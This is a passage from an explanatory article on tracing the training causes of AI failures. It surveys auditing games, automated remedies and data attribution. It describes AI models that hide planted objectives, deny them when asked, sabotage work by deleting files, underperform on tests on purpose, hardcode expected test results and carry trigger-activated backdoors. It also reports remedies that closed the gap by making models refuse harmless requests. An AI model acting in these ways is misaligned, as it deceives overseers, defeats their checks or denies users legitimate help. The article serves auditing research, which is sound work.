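Raising a score from 60% to 70%, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas. For sycophancy, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap. *A3*, an earlier system by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), also reduced sycophancy and some other failures through automated fine-tuning.

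None of this shows what caused the ten failures. Other AI agents first surveyed the literature, including work on how each failure arises in training, but the study didn't test those explanations by removing data or rewards from the target models' original training. The agents' choice of method is also poor evidence about causes, because it followed the dominant literature on each failure, according to Chen and colleagues. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation.

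One comparison of treatments for sycophancy does not establish its cause. Agents that could use any permitted data but only ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the full output probabilities of a copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data, but the original model could still have learned sycophancy entirely from its data. Each condition also had only one run. In a related set of single runs, agents with a prepared literature review but no internet access did better than agents with everything, 29.4% against 23.3%. The researchers say that repeated runs varied by more than the differences between these conditions.

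The study also includes a remedy that works regardless of the cause, which is to make the model refuse more requests. When Chen and colleagues scored agents only on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, while methods that passed the over-refusal check closed 43.1%. In another experiment, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too much.

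A successful remedy can still rule out some explanations. If a model stops giving in to users after being trained on the answers it gives without pressure, it could already produce those answers, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

Whether a fix lasts also depends on the cause. A failure that came from a reward may return if the developer keeps training with that reward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The same agents could look for causes in Olmo 3 7B, the target model for two of the failures. Its training data is public, so they could repeat part of its post-training without the suspect examples.

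### Smaller and shorter experiments

The computing power needed for retraining depends mainly on how early in training the suspected cause acted. If it acted during preference training, and that stage uses 2% of the computing power of a full training run, the twelve runs of a two-by-two design together use about a quarter of a full run. If the suspected cause is spread through the pretraining text, the same design requires twelve full runs.

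Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to reduce the computation required by running ten pretraining experiments at once. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion weights and changed 1.8% of the data, for instance by adding texts about fictional entities or planting a trigger that makes the model reveal its prompt. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. The method relies on the experiments not affecting one another. They checked this with short continued-pretraining runs and found negligible interactions. But an investigator can't assume that two suspected causes of the same failure are independent.

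Smaller models are the most common substitute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Changing the dataset generally affected a model with 57 million weights much as it affected one with 760 million, though the smaller model took 175 times less compute to train. The smallest models, with 40 million weights, were less reliable on two of the six tests. On some tasks, small models could be used to predict how the dataset would affect the large one even when their own answers were no better than guesses. An investigator studying a failure that a small model rarely shows should therefore compare the probabilities of failing and normal responses, as with early checkpoints.

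The training settings can undermine such comparisons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. They explain this by approximating the change in test loss after one training step with learning rate $\eta$:

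$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,c .$$

Here $g$ measures how well the training gradient aligns with the test gradient, and $c$ measures the curvature of the test loss along the step. Suppose dataset A has $g=1$ and $c=2$, and dataset B has $g=0.8$ and $c=0.5$. At a step size of $\eta=0.1$, training on A lowers the test loss by 0.090 and training on B lowers it by 0.078. At $\eta=0.4$, A lowers it by 0.24 and B by 0.28.

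They remedy this by training the small models with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 versions of the pretraining data, the small model's ranking then correlated at more than 0.95 with the ranking from a billion-weight model, which they had tuned separately for each version. Separate tuning makes sense for a developer choosing data for its next model. But someone explaining a failure in an existing model should keep that model's settings, because they need to know what effect the suspected cause had under those settings.

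Both studies mostly measured loss, and neither tested misbehaviour such as blackmail or sycophancy. A small model may lack the ability a failure requires. Aamir and Bin Adil's results on models that give in to objections suggest that the mechanism may also differ with size. Chen and colleagues' remedies did carry over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but that doesn't show that a cause found in a small model also applies to a larger one.

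Short fine-tuning runs introduce the suspected data at a different point in training from the original run. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model had almost completely forgotten minor contamination by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on the same material at the end would leave no time for forgetting and could exaggerate its effect. It could also understate the effect, because later safety training may already have made the model resistant to data that would have changed it earlier. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint avoids both problems if the investigator also repeats the later stages.

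### Comparing the interventions

The table assumes the controls described above. A positive result from a smaller model applies to the original only if the effect carries over.

| Intervention | A positive result supports | A null result leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove examples | The examples helped cause the failure | Other examples may teach the same behaviour | Training data, an earlier checkpoint and the training pipeline |
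| Reverse labels | The behaviour is sensitive to these labels | The pairs may matter through something both responses share | The same, with preference labels |
| Drop a reward component | The component helped cause the failure | Another component may reward the behaviour, or earlier training may have taught it | The reward, a checkpoint from before it applied and the pipeline |
| Vary the dose | The failure depends on how much of the suspect the model sees | The effect may have levelled off below the lowest dose tested | The same as for removal, with a budget for more runs |
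| Plant the cause in a clean model | The suspect can produce the failure | It may need a higher dose, a second cause or a larger model | Weights of a clean model and the means to train it |
| Remove two suspects separately and together | They contribute separately, jointly or as substitutes | A third cause may be sufficient | The pipeline and a budget for about twelve runs |
| Apply a filter, an instruction or new training | The treatment suppresses the failure | The treatment may be too weak or aimed at the wrong thing | Queries for a filter or instruction, weights for new training |

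## How often do investigators find the true cause?

Retraining can confirm a cause only if the investigator suspects the right one. Nobody knows how often that happens with natural failures, because there is no independent record of their true causes. Researchers therefore test investigators on flaws planted deliberately. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and others try to find it. A model built for such research is called a model organism. Success rates in these games depend heavily on whether investigators must pick out the flawed model, describe what it does wrong, or identify the training that caused the flaw.

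### The hidden-objective game

In the best-known auditing game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often. On its own this looks like a meaningless quirk, but the hidden objective connects it to the model's other symptoms.

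*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, since the 95% interval is 19% to 99%.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, were key to winning. Training data helps because a model can learn to deny its objective in conversation, but this doesn't change the texts it learned the objective from. An investigator of a natural failure, however, may find no text that describes it. OLMo 2, for example, could learn that a word limit makes a harmful request acceptable even if no preference pair stated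 this.

A team wins the game by uncovering the objective. This takes more than listing symptoms, but the team doesn't have to show which training texts produced the objective or retrain the model without them.

### AI agents as auditors

Agents can play the same game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, while human auditors know the answer after playing once. Anthropic's investigator agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

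Pooling reports from several agents helps only if someone can tell which report is right. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the true cause, at least one would find it 75% of the time. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar models, despite Anthropic's precautions.

Anthropic tested two other agents on planted behaviours, though neither had to explain where a behaviour came from. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other searches for problems without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

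AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They did this by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then trained the models not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

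| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teamer | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forcing the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote the varied inputs. Without these inputs, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation can also expose its training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it wrote user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and this clue helped the agent identify the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

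Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion. One model hardcoded the expected test results when it couldn't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents investigating the model responded by asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

Success rates also depend on how well researchers build a tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved honesty tool succeeded 83% to 91% of the time on AuditBench models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool.

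AuditBench gives an agent credit for naming the behaviour, even if the agent can't tell whether conversations or documents taught it. The agent can submit ten guesses and needs only one to be correct. A vague guess such as "the model seems biased" counts as a failure, as *Distill to Detect* (2026) explains. But an agent can make nine specific, wrong guesses without penalty, though in a real investigation each could waste a retraining run. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

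### Telling bad models from harmless ones

Games that include harmless models can measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files. A human auditor with two hours and the results of an automated red-teamer classified all five correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

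On its own, the automated red-teamer flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear sabotage by the other two, but that evidence got lost in summaries and averages over thousands of transcripts. Suppose 10 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2. The average is then only 0.035 higher than if every transcript scored 2, which is easy to miss if harmless models also misbehave in minor ways. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

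In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the auditors had to work out which models and which tests. The two models had not learned to hide their sabotage, which made the auditors' task easier. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team still classified only one of the five models correctly. Neither game required the auditors to find what in the training had made the models behave this way.

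### Finding the training examples

Data attribution benchmarks start from a known behaviour, which is what investigators have at the end of these games. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests two tasks that resemble an investigation, finding unsafe examples and finding the texts that support a fact, and one that does not, choosing useful training data.

For the safety task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first and about 0.01 for a random order. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included harmful requests with safe answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and, for comparison, a classifier that judges the text itself.

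| Method | Ordinary conversations | Safe look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The methods failed on the look-alikes because these resemble unsafe examples in subject and style. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would therefore delete some that teach the model to refuse, which could make the failure worse. WildGuard can tell look-alikes from unsafe examples, but only for kinds of harm it already recognises.

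For facts, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting texts so that keyword matching would not be enough. On the same model, gradient similarity found 62.6% of the relevant texts within its top 50, while keyword search found 31.3%. They conclude that attribution consistently beats simpler methods on this task, but activation similarity, which they class as a simple baseline, found 62.5%, and LESS, another attribution method, found only 49.1%.

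Both tasks mainly measure whether a method finds the labelled examples, which may not be the ones that taught the model. Jiao and colleagues therefore also ran some retraining experiments. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces CATT, a benchmark with more reliable labels. It fine-tunes models on invented facts that don't appear in pretraining, so the documents that define a fact are its only possible source. Labels this reliable are much harder to create for a tendency like flattery, which a model could learn from many sources.

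*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests cause more directly. The researchers planted a backdoor that a trigger activates only in certain prompts, where it succeeded 80.9% of the time. They used TracIn to look for the training examples responsible. Average precision was 0.872 when they measured the behaviour by the answer's logit, but 0.481 when they used the loss on the response. Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the logit-based ranking cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5% and barely affected accuracy on clean prompts.

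This result confirms that those examples were a cause of the backdoor. But the researchers knew exactly when the backdoor should activate. An investigator who had found only part of the trigger might choose a poor measure and blame the wrong data. A single good ranking can also be luck, as Nautiyal found with BehaviorTrace's planted trigger.

None of these tests measures how often investigators trace an unexplained failure all the way to the training signal that caused it. If auditors found half of all failures and correctly traced half of those, they would identify the cause of only a quarter. We can't calculate the real figure by multiplying the published rates, because they come from different models and kinds of flaw.

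### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Even a perfect score on planted flaws might be weak evidence that investigators can find natural ones, because planting a flaw by fine-tuning may leave traces that make it easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a single topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. One model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on sequences of numbers. With the difference added, its joke about a barista and a physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

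A GPT-5 agent investigated 33 model organisms using information from their activations. With up to five test prompts per model, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent limited to chat did so for 39%, with up to 50 prompts. The relative difference was larger for details. The agent with activation information described the training accurately in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

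Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training text concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by always expecting cakes. To test this, they reset the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference to its value in the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the change were overfitting. Broad chat training left few or no such traces, so a tool that relies on them may fail on a model with ordinary post-training.

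AuditBench gives some support to this objection. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations, half of them ordinary. The hardest group was also trained more strongly against confessing, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of narrow data alone.

Planted flaws in the games are in some ways harder to find than natural ones. Many of the models have learned to conceal their behaviour, whereas GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins openly. But the auditors know that there may be something to find, and often roughly what kind of thing, which makes the search easier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that detectors for specific failures, such as backdoors or reward hacking, depend on knowing in advance which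 behaviour to look for.

One way to answer the objection is to mix ordinary text into the planted data. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding one ordinary text for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, no agent's average score was above the level for naming the topic. But mixing also made the models learn the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

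Mixing hides the traces from one method, but not from every method. Kocher and colleagues compare the logits of the two models for every possible next token $v$ after a text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x).$$

They then count which tokens most often get the largest boosts across many unrelated texts. This found more tokens related to the planted topic than Minder and colleagues' method did, even when the dataset mixed in two ordinary texts for each planted one. Mixing in ordinary texts may therefore hide a flaw from one tool but not another. On models with injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without prompts aimed at them.

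Investigators can also study failures that nobody planted, such as the one Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2. This avoids the artefacts of planting, but there is no known cause to check the findings against, so nobody can say what caused the harmful responses that remained after retraining. One case is also too few to calculate a success rate.

### What developers publish

Published investigations can't provide that rate either, because developers choose which ones to publish. Suppose a company investigates 20 failures. It finds the true cause of eight, settles on a plausible but wrong cause for four, and gives up on the other eight. If it publishes only the 12 that produced an answer, every published investigation will include an explanation, but a third of those explanations will be wrong, and the company will have found the true cause in only 40% of all its investigations.

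Outsiders don't know how often investigators find the true cause, because they can't count investigations that developers keep private. Developers don't withhold every inconclusive result, though. Anthropic published its investigation of Mythos 5, which found a remedy but no root cause.

Selection can also happen within one investigation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose an attribution method that supports their claim after other methods contradicted it. Selective reporting can mislead even without bad faith. If five independent methods each have a 10% chance of wrongly implicating the same dataset, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, and a report that mentions only that method will look convincing.

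Outsiders can't check a reported training cause in a closed model, but with an open model they may be able to repeat the whole experiment. Repeating it requires the training data, the training code and checkpoints from before the suspect stage. Xiao and Aranguri say OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model family to release all three for post-training.

A developer that won't release its training logs could still make its claims about causes easier to judge. It could register each investigation at the start, list the suspected causes and planned tests before retraining, and later publish the outcome even if it found no cause. An outside auditor with confidential access could then compare the register with the logs and check for runs missing from the register.

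Outsiders could also test the investigators more independently. Treutlein and colleagues' game was Anthropic's test of its own audit, with an Anthropic researcher as the auditor. Instead, an outside team could plant flaws in copies of a developer's model, using examples or rewards hidden in the model's normal post-training. The developer's staff would then name the responsible training signal, and retraining without that signal would show whether they were right. Including some unmodified copies would show how often the staff blame a cause that isn't there.
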